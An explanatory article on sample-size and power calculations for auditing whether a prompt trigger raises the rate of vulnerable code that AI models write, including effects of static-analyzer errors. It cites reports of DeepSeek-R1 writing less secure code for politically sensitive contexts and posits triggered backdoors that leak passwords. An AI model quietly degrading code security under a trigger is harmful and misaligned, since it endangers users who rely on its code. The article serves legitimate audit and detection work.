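# Sample Sizes for Detecting Small Rises in the Vulnerability Rate of AI-Generated Code

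## What the comparison measures and what a sample size calculation promises

Code models are language models that write software from plain-language requests. Some of the code they write is insecure. For example, it may insert a user's input directly into a database query or store a password in readable form. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs generated by GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. Newer models do better on many tests, but insecure code remains common.

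The share of insecure code may also depend on the circumstances of the request. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by the security company CrowdStrike, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. An auditor checking for such an effect has to compare two rates, neither close to zero. The auditor also has to decide beforehand how much code to collect, and a sample size calculation gives that number.

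A few terms recur throughout. A *task* is a coding assignment that the auditor sends to the model many times, and a *completion* is one piece of code that the model returns for one prompt. The *trigger* is the word or context suspected of making the code less secure. Completions without it form the *baseline arm* of the comparison, and completions with it form the *trigger arm*. The *vulnerability rate* of an arm is the share of its completions that are vulnerable. Each arm has a true rate, the share that would emerge if the model answered without end, and an observed rate in the sample at hand. The true rate without the trigger is the *baseline rate*. The *rise* is the true rate with the trigger minus the baseline rate, in percentage points. (Points matter here. CrowdStrike's step from 19% to 27.2% is a rise of 8.2 points, and the "almost 50%" in its report is the relative increase.)

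Each completion also needs a verdict on whether it is vulnerable. The *reference label* is the verdict that the audit treats as true, and it can come from expert review, security tests that run the code against an attack, or a working exploit. Such labels are slow to produce, so auditors often use a *static analyzer*, a program such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit that searches source code for vulnerabilities without running it. Analyzers make mistakes, sometimes large ones. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that on one set of Copilot code, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. For now, we assume that every label is correct.

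### An invented audit: 400 against 450

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 completions without a suspected trigger and finds 400 of them vulnerable, then collects 1,000 with the trigger and finds 450 vulnerable. The auditor has to determine whether the trigger raises the vulnerability rate or the difference is due to chance.

The observed rates differ, but two batches of 1,000 from the very same model and prompt would differ too. If the true rate were exactly 40%, the count of vulnerable completions would land anywhere between about 370 and 430 in most batches, and a gap of 20 between two batches would be unremarkable. A gap of 50 is less ordinary. If the trigger did nothing and both arms shared a true rate of 42.5%, chance would still produce a gap of 50 or more, in one direction or the other, in 2 to 3% of such audits. (This figure and the others derived from the invented audit are the writer's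 own arithmetic, and they treat completions as independent draws, which repeated answers to the same task usually are not.)

Whether 2 to 3% is small enough depends on the *false alarm risk* the auditor will accept, which is the probability that the test reports a difference when the true rates are equal. Many auditors set it at 5% by convention. NIST's *Product and Process Comparisons*, a chapter of the American standards institute's statistics handbook, calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and advises making it before the test. With 1,000 completions per arm and a 5% risk, the test reports a difference when the gap is at least about 44 vulnerable completions, so the observed gap of 50 is large enough. The test is two-sided because a trigger could in principle lower the vulnerability rate, so a large enough fall would also count as a difference.

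So the auditor may report a rise, but this doesn't show that 1,000 completions per arm was a good plan. Suppose the true rates are 40% and 45%. The observed gap will average 50 completions but vary from one audit to the next, and in nearly four audits out of ten it will fall short of the 44 needed to report a rise. Those auditors would miss the rise although they studied the same model and the same trigger. The probability of this is the *missed rise risk*. Its complement is *power*, the probability that the test detects a rise of a stated size if that rise exists. The invented audit has a power of about 62%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) note in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that researchers often call an experiment underpowered when its power is below 80%, and 80% is the target from here on.

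A stricter threshold for false alarms makes it easier to miss a real rise. For a given rise, the usual way to lower both risks is to collect more data. If the budget limits the number of completions, the auditor can instead calculate the *minimum detectable rise*, which is the smallest rise that those completions would reveal with the stated power. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for tests with a fixed number of questions, because it shows whether the test is worth running. In Miller's worked example, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), drawing more responses per question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%, with no change to the model or the questions.

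If the true rise is at least as large as the auditor assumed, and the other assumptions hold, the planned sample will detect it in at least 80% of audits. A negative result from such a sample is therefore decent evidence against a rise of that size, but only weak evidence against one half as large. A negative result from a small sample is weak evidence against either. NIST notes that in any test, failure to reject the assumption of no difference may only mean that there is not yet enough data.

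Small samples also exaggerate the rises they detect. With 200 completions per arm, the observed gap must reach about ten points to be statistically significant. If the true rise is five points, roughly one audit in six will find a gap that large, and each of those audits will report a rise at least twice as large as the real one. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer the second of two dialogue systems. A sample of 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time and, when it does, overstates it slightly on average. A sample of 25 detects it about 30% of the time and overstates it badly. So when a small experiment finds a large trigger effect, a larger repetition will probably find a smaller one, even if the effect is real.

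### Why one vulnerable completion proves nothing

Security testers are used to a different kind of search, for behavior that should never occur in ordinary completions. For example, they might check whether a model inserts code that sends the user's passwords to an outside server when a trigger appears in its input. One confirmed case is enough to show that the model can do this, and the tester can publish the code as evidence.

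A sample with no vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that observing zero events does not justify believing that the risk is zero, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) calls their discussion seminal. Such a sample can still bound the true rate using the "rule of three", which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) describes as the classical approach. Under this rule, 1,000 completions with no vulnerabilities give a 95% upper limit of about 0.3%.

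In the 400-against-450 audit, no single completion can show that the trigger had an effect. A vulnerable completion from the trigger arm may have a shocking flaw, such as a password in plain sight, but the 400 vulnerable completions in the baseline arm may be just as bad. If the observed rates were exactly the true ones, and the trigger only ever added vulnerabilities, then about 50 of the 450, or one in nine, would be vulnerable because of the trigger. Nothing in the code would mark which ones they are, so the only evidence is the two totals. CrowdStrike's report includes a striking example of insecure payment code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a customer in Tibet, next to a secure answer to the same request without Tibet. The pair shows what kind of flaw is at issue, but a model with a 19% baseline will produce such pairs by chance. CrowdStrike says that the effect holds only "in the long-term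 average".

Detecting a rise takes far fewer completions when the baseline is zero than when it is high. If the trigger causes the password-stealing code in 5% of completions and the baseline is truly zero, 32 completions with the trigger give an 80% chance of catching at least one case. With a 40% baseline, even 1,000 completions in each arm give less than an 80% chance of detecting the same five-point rise.

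### What counts as vulnerable, and out of what

The figures 400 and 450 depend on several definitions, and changing those definitions can shrink the rise, enlarge it or turn it into a fall.

The vulnerability rate depends first on which weaknesses count. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cryptographic code in Python, counts a completion as vulnerable if it contains any vulnerability on its list. It also names one target weakness for each task and records the others separately. Each of its 150 tasks comes in three versions that differ only in the security guidance. Across seven models, 76.9% of completions were vulnerable under misleading guidance, 74.2% under no guidance and 71.7% under explicit instructions to be secure. The instructions often removed the weakness they mentioned, but other weaknesses remained, so the overall rate hardly changed.

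The same masking can hide a trigger. Suppose that 40% of completions already contain some flaw and that the trigger puts a hard-coded password into an extra 5% of completions, chosen at random. Two in five of those were already vulnerable, so the any-weakness rate rises by only three points, while the rate for hard-coded passwords rises by the full five, and from a lower baseline. An auditor who suspects a particular weakness therefore does better to count only that weakness, but this count will miss a trigger that acts through a different one.

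The size of the measured difference also depends on the unit of counting. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) counts a task as vulnerable if at least one of its sampled programs fails the security tests. This is a sensible measure of exposure for someone who will generate code repeatedly, but it shrinks differences when the baseline is high. With five completions per task, raising the chance of a flaw in each completion from 40% to 45% raises the share of vulnerable tasks by less than three points, from 92.2% to 95.0%.

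Code that does nothing contains no vulnerability, as Santos de Moura and colleagues point out, and *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) warns that a high security rate alongside a low rate of working code can be a sign of such output. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) therefore excludes completions that fail their functional requirements and computes the vulnerability rate on the rest. *SEEK* (2026) reports the share of all completions that are secure, the share that are both secure and working, and security among the tasks where the code works.

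The insecure share of all completions and the insecure share of working completions can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the share of completions that worked rose from 69% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 94% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of all completions that worked but were insecure went from about 31% to 28%, a change too small to be statistically significant. Among working completions alone, the insecure share fell from about 44% to 30% (own arithmetic from the published figures), which looks like a clear improvement.

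Ren (2026), in *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, argues for the second denominator because dividing by all completions mixes changes in coding ability with changes in security. This concern is reasonable, and in a trigger audit the mixing can even reverse the result. Suppose 800 of 1,000 baseline completions work and 320 of those are vulnerable, while 600 of 1,000 trigger completions work and 270 of those are vulnerable. The vulnerability rate among working completions rises from 40% to 45%, but the share of all completions that both work and are vulnerable falls from 32% to 27%.

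But restricting the count to working code can also mislead, because the trigger may affect which completions work. If it breaks code mostly on easy, safe tasks, more of the working completions will come from harder tasks with higher vulnerability rates, and the overall rate will rise even if the model is no more likely to write vulnerable code on any given task. Counting over all completions avoids this problem because the trigger cannot change how many prompts the auditor sent. Neither denominator is right for every purpose. Ren recommends always reporting the share of code that works alongside the vulnerability rate among working code, which seems like the minimum for a trigger audit.

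Refusals raise the same difficulty more sharply, and they are not rare. DeepSeek-R1 declined 45% of CrowdStrike's requests that mentioned Falun Gong. Suppose a model declines 100 of 1,000 requests with the trigger and none without it, and that 45% of the code it writes with the trigger is vulnerable, compared with 40% without it. Counting refusals as safe completions lowers the trigger arm's rate to 40.5%, a rise of only half a point. Excluding them gives a rise of five points, but leaves 900 completions in that arm, perhaps with a different mix of tasks.

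An auditor has to settle all of this before drawing the sample. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators define what they measure "precisely and in advance", mainly to keep the results interpretable. Doing so also limits the risk of a false alarm. An auditor who tries four definitions of vulnerability and reports whichever shows a rise has four chances at a false alarm. If the definitions were unrelated, the risk would grow from 5% to almost 19%. Because they overlap, the risk would be lower than that, but still above the 5% that the auditor claims.

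Once the definitions and the two risks are fixed, the number of completions needed depends on three quantities. The first is the rise the auditor wants to be able to detect, which should be the smallest that would matter in practice, not the one the auditor hopes to see. Smaller rises need more data. The second is the variance of the outcomes. A yes-or-no outcome varies most when both answers are equally common, so a baseline near 40% is close to the worst case, and differences between tasks can add to the variance. The third is measurement error. An analyzer that misses half of the vulnerable completions in both arms, and never flags a sound one, would turn rates of 40% and 45% into 20% and 22.5%, halving the measured rise.

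## The formula for comparing two vulnerability rates

A short formula turns the rise and the variance into a number of completions. Write p1 for the baseline rate, p2 for the true rate in the trigger arm, and Δ for the rise, p2 − p1. As before, the derivation assumes that every label is correct and that completions are independent, so that the outcome of one tells the auditor nothing about the outcome of another. (Correlated outcomes change the number needed.)

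### From one completion to the size of an arm

Each completion scores 1 if it is vulnerable and 0 if it is not. In an arm with true rate p, the expected score is p, and the variance of a single score (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p). This is 0.24 at a rate of 40% and 0.2475 at 45%. The arm's observed rate is the average of n independent scores, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n.

The auditor looks at the difference between two observed rates. Both rates contain chance error, so their variances add, and with n completions per arm the difference has variance [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n. The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed difference and the true one. With 1,000 completions per arm and true rates of 40% and 45%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points.

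In large samples the observed difference follows a bell curve. If the trigger does nothing, the curve centers on zero, and 95% of it lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero. An auditor who accepts a 5% false alarm risk therefore reports a difference only if it is larger than that. The number 1.96 is z_α/2, where α is the false alarm risk, halved because a two-sided test splits it between rises and falls. If the trigger raises the rate by Δ, the curve centers on Δ instead, and the auditor wants 80% of it to lie above the threshold. For that, the threshold must sit 0.84 standard errors below Δ. The number 0.84 is z_β, where β is the missed rise risk of 20%. The distance from zero to Δ must therefore be 1.96 plus 0.84 standard errors:

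Δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of completions per arm:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / Δ²

For a baseline of 40% and a rise to 45%, the squared sum of the z values is 7.85, the two variances add up to 0.4875, and Δ² is 0.0025. The result is 1,531 completions per arm, or 3,062 in all. That is about half as many again as in the invented audit, whose 1,000 per arm gave a power of only 62%. Raising the power to 90% would take 2,049 per arm. (These sample sizes and the others for code audits below are the writer's own arithmetic, rounded up to whole completions.)

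Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, credits the formula to a textbook by Rosner, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* derives a more general version for language model tests by the same steps. Vorburger and Munoz (2009), in *Approximations to Power When Comparing Two Small Independent Proportions*, trace a slightly more careful variant to Fleiss's 1973 book *Statistical Methods for Rates and Proportions*. This variant sets the false alarm threshold using the average of the two rates, because both arms share one rate if there is no effect. The *Sample Size Calculator* from NIVEDI, an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, offers both Fleiss's variant and a simplified one that uses the average rate throughout. For 40% against 45%, Fleiss's variant gives 1,534 and the simplified one gives 1,535, so the choice hardly matters here.

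### High baselines and small rises

The table applies the formula to six baseline rates. In the middle column, the trigger raises each baseline by five percentage points. In the right-hand column, it raises each baseline by one eighth, the same relative increase as from 40% to 45%.

| Baseline rate | Completions per arm, rise of 5 points | Completions per arm, relative increase of one eighth |
|---|---|---|
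| 1% | 209 | 105,607 |
| 5% | 432 | 20,211 |
| 20% | 1,091 | 4,200 |
| 40% | 1,531 | 1,531 |
| 50% | 1,562 | 997 |
| 60% | 1,468 | 641 |

The values in the middle column rise and fall with the variance, which is largest at 50% and shrinks toward zero at either end. When few completions are vulnerable, the observed rate varies little between samples, so a rise of five percentage points is easier to detect. At 40%, chance variation is much larger and can hide the same rise. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from the MRC CBU research unit in Cambridge, shows the same pattern for ten-point gaps. Comparing 10% with 20% requires 201 per group, while comparing 40% with 50% requires 389.

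The size of the rise matters even more. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many completions. Detecting a rise from 40% to 42.5% takes 6,083 completions per arm, about four times as many as detecting a rise to 45%. Detecting a rise to 42% takes 9,490. By comparison, moving the baseline anywhere between 20% and 50% changes the number by less than half. An auditor negotiating a budget should therefore think most carefully about the smallest rise worth detecting.

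Rules of thumb from other kinds of tests can mislead here because their variances differ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* suggests that new tests of language models should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example where 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference. That example assumes graded scores and compares two models on the same questions, which reduces the variance term to 0.11. For independent yes-or-no outcomes near 40%, the variance term is more than four times as large, and detecting a three-point rise takes 4,231 completions per arm.

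### Relative increases and Cohen's h

In the right-hand column of the table, the required number of completions rises as the baseline falls, the opposite of the trend in the middle column. With a fixed relative increase, a lower baseline also means a smaller rise in percentage points, and the square of that rise falls faster than the variance. The number of completions is then roughly proportional to (1 − p1)/p1, the odds that a baseline completion is not vulnerable.

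A relative increase can't determine the sample size without a baseline rate. A 50% increase in the vulnerability rate could be a rise from 2% to 3%, which takes 3,823 completions per arm to detect, or from 40% to 60%, which takes 95. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) list planning on a relative difference as the characteristic pitfall of this type of comparison in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*.

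Cohen's h is a third way to express the gap. It applies a transformation to each rate before subtracting:

h = 2 arcsin √p2 − 2 arcsin √p1

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where observed rates vary little, so that a given h is about equally hard to detect at any baseline. Jacob Cohen's *A Power Primer* lists pairs of rates whose h is about 0.20, including 5% and 10%, 40% and 50%, and 90% and 95%. Each pair needs 392 cases per group, so a five-point difference near 0% or 100% is as easy to detect as a ten-point difference near 50%. The sample size formula also becomes simpler, n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² / h², and the widely used R package pwr uses this version. For 40% against 45%, h is 0.101 and n is 1,534.

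Cohen's h is useful for comparing rises from different baselines, but auditors need another basis for deciding how many points would matter in practice. Cohen called an h of 0.20 "small", which at a 40% baseline is a ten-point rise. An auditor who planned for that rise and collected 392 completions per arm would detect a five-point rise only about 29% of the time. Naqvi and colleagues call Cohen's conventions "a last resort".

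### One-sided tests, exact tests and the continuity correction

An auditor who cares only about rises can use a one-sided test, which puts the whole 5% false alarm risk on rises. This lowers the threshold from 1.96 to 1.645 standard errors and cuts the sample in the running example by about a fifth, from 1,531 to 1,206 per arm. Cohen's tables show the same proportional reduction, from 392 to 309 per group.

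A one-sided test needs a smaller sample, but it cannot detect a trigger that lowers the vulnerability rate. This could happen if, for example, the model writes more cautiously when a prompt mentions a sensitive customer. An auditor who looks at the data first and then tests in the direction of the observed gap also has a false alarm risk of 10%, not 5%. Naqvi and colleagues treat two-sided tests as the default and want an explicit justification for anything else. This seems right for a trigger audit, since the auditor rarely knows in advance what the trigger does.

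The formula also uses a bell curve to approximate the counts of vulnerable completions. Because counts are whole numbers, a smooth curve fits them poorly in small samples. Gan's condition for using the formula is that each arm should be expected to contain at least five vulnerable completions and five sound ones. The top row of the table doesn't meet this condition, because 209 completions at a 1% baseline would contain only about two vulnerable ones. Exact tests avoid the approximation. The best known, Fisher's exact test, computes the probability of a false alarm directly from the counts. It keeps that probability at or below 5%, usually well below, so it needs somewhat more data to detect the same rise.

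The *continuity correction* adjusts the sample size for this. According to StatPages' *Proportion Difference Power / Sample Size Calculation*, it adds about 2/Δ to each arm, which is 40 completions for a five-point rise. At a 40% baseline, the correction raises the number from 1,531 to about 1,574, an increase of less than 3%. An auditor who collected only 1,531 and then ran Fisher's test would still have about 79% power. At a 1% baseline, the correction raises the number from 209 to about 250. According to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Sample Size Calculator*, the error of a corrected formula is no more than 1% over fairly wide ranges of rates and sample sizes.

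The transformation behind Cohen's h is least accurate when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. It gives only 181 completions for a step from 1% to 6%. Casagrande, Pike and Smith (1978) note in *The Power Function of the “Exact” Test for Comparing Two Binomial Distributions* that sample sizes computed this way are too low for the exact test. Vorburger and Munoz found that with 30 cases per group and rates of 0.1% and 7.5%, the uncorrected arcsine formula gave a power of 60%, while the true power of Fisher's test was 6%. These errors matter when an auditor counts only one rare weakness, but they don't change the plan much at the baselines typical of generated code with a thousand or more completions.

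### One baseline arm for several triggers

Auditors often suspect more than one trigger. Each trigger needs its own arm, but all of them can share the baseline arm, and then it pays to make that arm larger than the others. If the baseline arm is r times as large as a trigger arm, the trigger arm needs

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p1(1 − p1)/r + p2(1 − p2)] / Δ²

For a single trigger, equal arms are close to optimal. *Estimating sample sizes for binary, ordered categorical, and continuous outcomes* (1995) states that equal groups usually give the most power. In the running example, making the baseline arm twice as large as the trigger arm cuts the trigger arm from 1,531 to 1,154 completions, but the baseline arm grows to 2,308 and the total rises from 3,062 to 3,462. Even with unlimited baseline completions, the trigger arm would still need 778, because it has its own chance variation.

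Four separate comparisons, one per trigger and each with its own baseline arm, would take 12,248 completions. Sharing one baseline arm, with 1,531 completions in every arm, reduces the total to 7,655. Using 2,308 completions for the shared baseline and 1,154 for each trigger reduces it further, to 6,924. For k triggers and a baseline arm r times the size of each trigger arm, the total is roughly proportional to (r + k)(1 + 1/r), which is smallest when r is the square root of k.

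When the comparisons share a baseline arm, an error in it affects all of them. If the baseline rate is, by chance, three points too low, all four triggers will look three points more harmful than they are. Testing four triggers also gives the auditor four chances of a false alarm. When a study tests several hypotheses, Cohen recommends a 1% risk of a false alarm for each, which raises his 392 cases per group to 584. The baseline completions also have to come from the same model, settings and tasks as the others, so even a large baseline arm from an earlier audit is unsuitable if the provider has since updated the model.

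### Triggers that affect only some tasks

So far we have assumed that the trigger raises the vulnerability rate on every task. A real trigger may affect only certain tasks, such as those that handle passwords. If it affects a fraction f of the tasks and raises the rate there by a local rise δ, the average rise over all tasks is only f × δ, an effect called *dilution*. Since n is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the average rise, it grows roughly as 1/f².

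Suppose a trigger raises the vulnerability rate from 40% to 60% on the tasks it affects. An auditor who tests only those tasks needs 95 completions per arm. If affected tasks make up a quarter of the task set, the average rise is five percentage points and the auditor needs 1,531 completions per arm, about 16 times as many. If they make up a tenth, the average rise is two points and the auditor needs 9,490, about 100 times as many. Completions from unaffected tasks add chance variation that hides the effect, so the auditor also needs more completions from affected tasks. In the sample of 1,531 per arm, about 383 come from affected tasks, four times the 95 needed when testing those tasks alone.

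Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients do not take their assigned treatment. Gan lists this nonadherence among the complications that reduce power and that simple sample size formulas omit.

The auditor can address this by concentrating on tasks where the trigger is likely to matter, and a rough guess is good enough. If the trigger affects half of the chosen tasks, the average rise in this example is ten points, and 385 completions per arm are enough. But the auditor has to choose the tasks before seeing the results, or choose them from one sample and test on a fresh one. Testing the tasks with the largest gaps on the same data used to pick them would produce an apparent trigger effect from chance alone. A result from a chosen subset is also weak evidence of how much vulnerable code the trigger causes overall. If a trigger raises the rate on some tasks and lowers it on others,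 the effects can cancel in the average, and then no number of completions over the whole set will reveal them.

### What a fixed number of completions can detect

Often the budget fixes the number of completions, and the auditor solves the formula for Δ to find the minimum detectable rise. Because p2 depends on Δ, the auditor first sets p2 equal to p1, computes Δ, and then repeats the calculation with the new p2. Two rounds are usually enough. With 1,000 completions per arm and a 40% baseline, the first round gives 6.1 percentage points and the second gives 6.2.

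| Completions per arm | Minimum detectable rise from 5% | Minimum detectable rise from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.9 points | 13.8 points |
| 500 | 4.6 points | 8.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 6.2 points |
| 2,000 | 2.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 5,000 | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |

Differences of one or two percentage points are hard to establish even with very large samples. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library whose power calculations rely on the same kind of approximation, to reanalyze the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. Near the bottom of the ranking, where models score about 70%, the minimum detectable difference is about 1.5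 points even without the correction (own arithmetic). Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models' answers as independent. Question-by-question data might have shown significant differences between some of these models.

Detecting a rise also takes fewer completions than measuring it precisely. With 1,531 completions per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the observed rise. If the observed rise is exactly five points, the interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5, which rules out zero but leaves open whether the trigger is a minor or a serious problem. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the width of this interval when the goal is to measure the size of an effect. To estimate the rise to within one point either way, the auditor would need about 18,700 completions per arm.

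### When the guesses are wrong

The auditor has to enter a baseline rate into the formula before measuring it, and published rates for generated code vary widely. Suppose the auditor assumes 20% and collects 1,091 completions per arm to detect a five-point rise, but the true baseline is 40%. The power is then 66%, and the minimum detectable rise is 5.9 points. If the auditor had assumed 5% and collected 432 per arm, the power would be only 32%.

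Errors in the assumed baseline matter far less in the upper range, because the variance is nearly flat around 50%. The worst case for a five-point rise is a step from 47.5% to 52.5%, which takes 1,566 completions per arm, only 35 more than the running example. An auditor who doesn't know the baseline can plan for that case. If the baseline turns out to be 20%, the sample will be 44% larger than necessary, which wastes completions but does no harm. This doesn't work for plans based on a relative increase. A sample of 1,531 per arm is enough to detect an increase of one eighth from 40%, but if the baseline is 20%, the same relative increase is only 2.5 points and the power is 39%.

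Overestimating the rise does about as much harm. If the auditor plans for a five-point rise and the true rise is three points, 1,531 completions per arm will detect it only 39% of the time. Published effects are a risky guide because small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect. Naqvi and colleagues suggest treating published effects as upper bounds and planning with the lower end of the confidence interval. They also advise against taking the effect size from a pilot. At these rates, a pilot of 100 completions per arm measures the rise only to within about 14 points either way. It measures the baseline to within about ten points, which is good enough. For any true baseline between 30% and 50%, the number needed to detect a five-point rise stays between 1,374 and 1,566 per arm.

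## How analyzer errors shrink the difference and raise the sample size

Few auditors can have experts review 3,062 completions, so auditors usually use a static analyzer instead. They then compare two *flag rates*, the shares of completions that the analyzer reports as vulnerable. The flag rate differs from the vulnerability rate because the analyzer misses some vulnerable code and flags some sound code. Its *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of vulnerable completions that it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of sound completions that it does not flag.

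### From vulnerability rate to flag rate

Suppose an analyzer has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 baseline completions, 400 are vulnerable and 600 are sound. On average, the analyzer flags 240 of the vulnerable ones and 60 of the sound ones, for a total of 300. Among 1,000 trigger completions, 450 are vulnerable and 550 are sound. On average, the analyzer flags 270 of the vulnerable ones and 55 of the sound ones, for a total of 325. The trigger set has 50 more vulnerable completions than the baseline set, but the analyzer flags only 25 more.

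For any vulnerability rate p, the flag rate p′ is

p′ = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms, subtracting one flag rate from the other gives

p2′ − p1′ = (Se + Sp − 1)(p2 − p1) = J·Δ

The factor J = Se + Sp − 1, called *Youden's J*, is the analyzer's chance of flagging a vulnerable completion minus its chance of flagging a sound one. In the example, J is 0.5. When the trigger makes 50 sound completions vulnerable, the analyzer correctly flags 30 of them. It would have wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 while they were sound, so the number of flags rises by 25.

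A plausible flag rate is weak evidence about J. At a true rate of 20%, this analyzer's false positives and missed vulnerabilities cancel out, so the flag rate is also 20%. But a five-point rise in the true rate would raise the flag rate by only 2.5 points.

### The cost in completions

The sample size formula stays the same, except that flag rates replace vulnerability rates:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p1′(1 − p1′) + p2′(1 − p2′)] / (J·Δ)²

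In the running example the flag rates are 30% and 32.5%, and the formula gives 5,393 completions per arm, 3.5 times the 1,531 needed with correct labels. An auditor who collected only 1,531 and relied on the analyzer would have a power of 32%, and the minimum detectable rise would be 9.5 points. (These figures and the others for code audits below are the writer's own arithmetic.)

Halving the difference would by itself quadruple the sample. The increase is a little smaller here because a flag rate of 30% has less variance than a vulnerability rate of 40%. At a low baseline, false positives increase the variance instead. For a rise from 1% to 6%, the flag rates are 10.5% and 13%, and the variance roughly triples. The number of completions needed per arm goes from 209 to 2,601, 12.5 times as many.

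If the rise is small, both arms have nearly the same variance, and the sample grows by a factor of

p′(1 − p′) / [J²·p(1 − p)]

This factor equals 1/φ², where φ is the correlation between the analyzer's flag and the reference label. If each flag and each label is scored as 1 or 0, both are 1 in a share Se·p of completions. Subtracting the product of their averages, p·p′, gives a covariance of J·p(1 − p). Dividing that by the product of their standard deviations gives φ = J·√(p(1 − p) / [p′(1 − p′)]), and 1/φ² is the factor above. At a 40% baseline, φ is 0.53 and 1/φ² is 3.5, so the auditor needs about 3.5 flags to learn as much about the rise as from one reference label.

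The correlation φ depends on the vulnerability rate as well as on the analyzer. The same analyzer has a φ of 0.53 at a rate of 40% but only 0.29 at 3.5%, the midpoint between 1% and 6%. So an auditor can use φ from a validation study only if the code in that study had a similar vulnerability rate to the code being audited. Even sensitivity and specificity may differ between the two sets of code, since they depend on the kinds of flaws present.

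Medical researchers have used this calculation to plan how to measure a real trial's outcome. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, considered using a language model to check whether doctors had recorded a conversation about a patient's goals of care. The trial had 1,256 patients per arm and an assumed baseline of 33.5%. With perfect labels, it could detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points with 80% power. With the model's estimated sensitivity of 82.5% and specificity of 89.2%, the smallest detectable difference grew to 7.6 points. Simulations of 10,000 trials per setting agreed closely with the formula. Detecting a 5.4-point difference with the model's labels would have taken about twice as many patients (own arithmetic).

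### False positives and missed vulnerabilities

The baseline rate determines whether false positives or missed vulnerabilities raise the sample size more. If the analyzer catches every vulnerability but produces false positives, the factor 1/φ² becomes 1 + (1 − Sp)/(Sp·p). If it produces no false positives but misses vulnerabilities, the factor becomes 1 + (1 − Se)/(Se·(1 − p)). At a 40% baseline, lowering specificity from 100% to 99% adds about 2.5% to the sample, and lowering sensitivity by the same amount adds about 1.7%. At a 1% baseline, the same changes add about 100% and 1%.

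False positives greatly increase the required sample size at low baselines because almost all of the code is sound. When 1% of the code is vulnerable, a specificity of 90% produces about ten false positives for every truly vulnerable completion, and the chance variation in those false positives makes the rise hard to detect. At a 40% baseline, both errors matter because the analyzer can miss a lot of vulnerable code and wrongly flag a lot of sound code. Above 50%, losing a point of sensitivity increases the required sample size more than losing a point of specificity.

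| Sensitivity | Specificity | Completions per arm, 40% to 45% | Completions per arm, 1% to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,531 | 209 |
| 100% | 90% | 1,932 | 882 |
| 60% | 100% | 3,310 | 355 |
| 60% | 90% | 5,393 | 2,601 |
| 80% | 80% | 4,322 | 2,999 |

The last two rows show that the analyzer with the higher J isn't always the better choice. The analyzer with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a J of 0.6. It needs fewer completions than the one with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity at the 40% baseline, but more at the 1% baseline, because it flags a fifth of all sound code. An auditor who can adjust the analyzer's strictness, for example by ignoring low-severity warnings, should choose the setting based on the expected baseline.

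Geneticists have found an even stronger imbalance between the effects of false positives and missed cases. *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors* (Edwards, Haynes and colleagues, 2005) examines studies that compare the genes of people diagnosed with a disease and people without the diagnosis. In its example of Alzheimer's disease, with a prevalence of 2%, wrongly diagnosing 1% of healthy people raised the required number of cases from 486 to 921. Missed diagnoses had almost no effect, because undiagnosed patients made up only a small share of the comparison group. Missed cases matter more in a code audit because vulnerable completions are the outcome it counts, and missing 40% of them raises the required sample by about two thirds even at very low baselines.

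Lee and colleagues removed the false positives by counting a conversation only if a person had confirmed a passage that the model flagged. With an estimated sensitivity of 92.6%, this lowered the detectable difference to 5.7 points. An auditor who did the same would move from the fourth row of the table to the third. This reduces the required sample size far more at the low baseline, where there is also less to read because the analyzer flags only about one completion in eight.

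### What equal errors do to the test

If the trigger has no effect and the analyzer is equally accurate in both arms, the two flag rates are equal. The test then reports a difference in 5% of audits, as planned. Equal errors reduce the test's power but do not change its false alarm risk.

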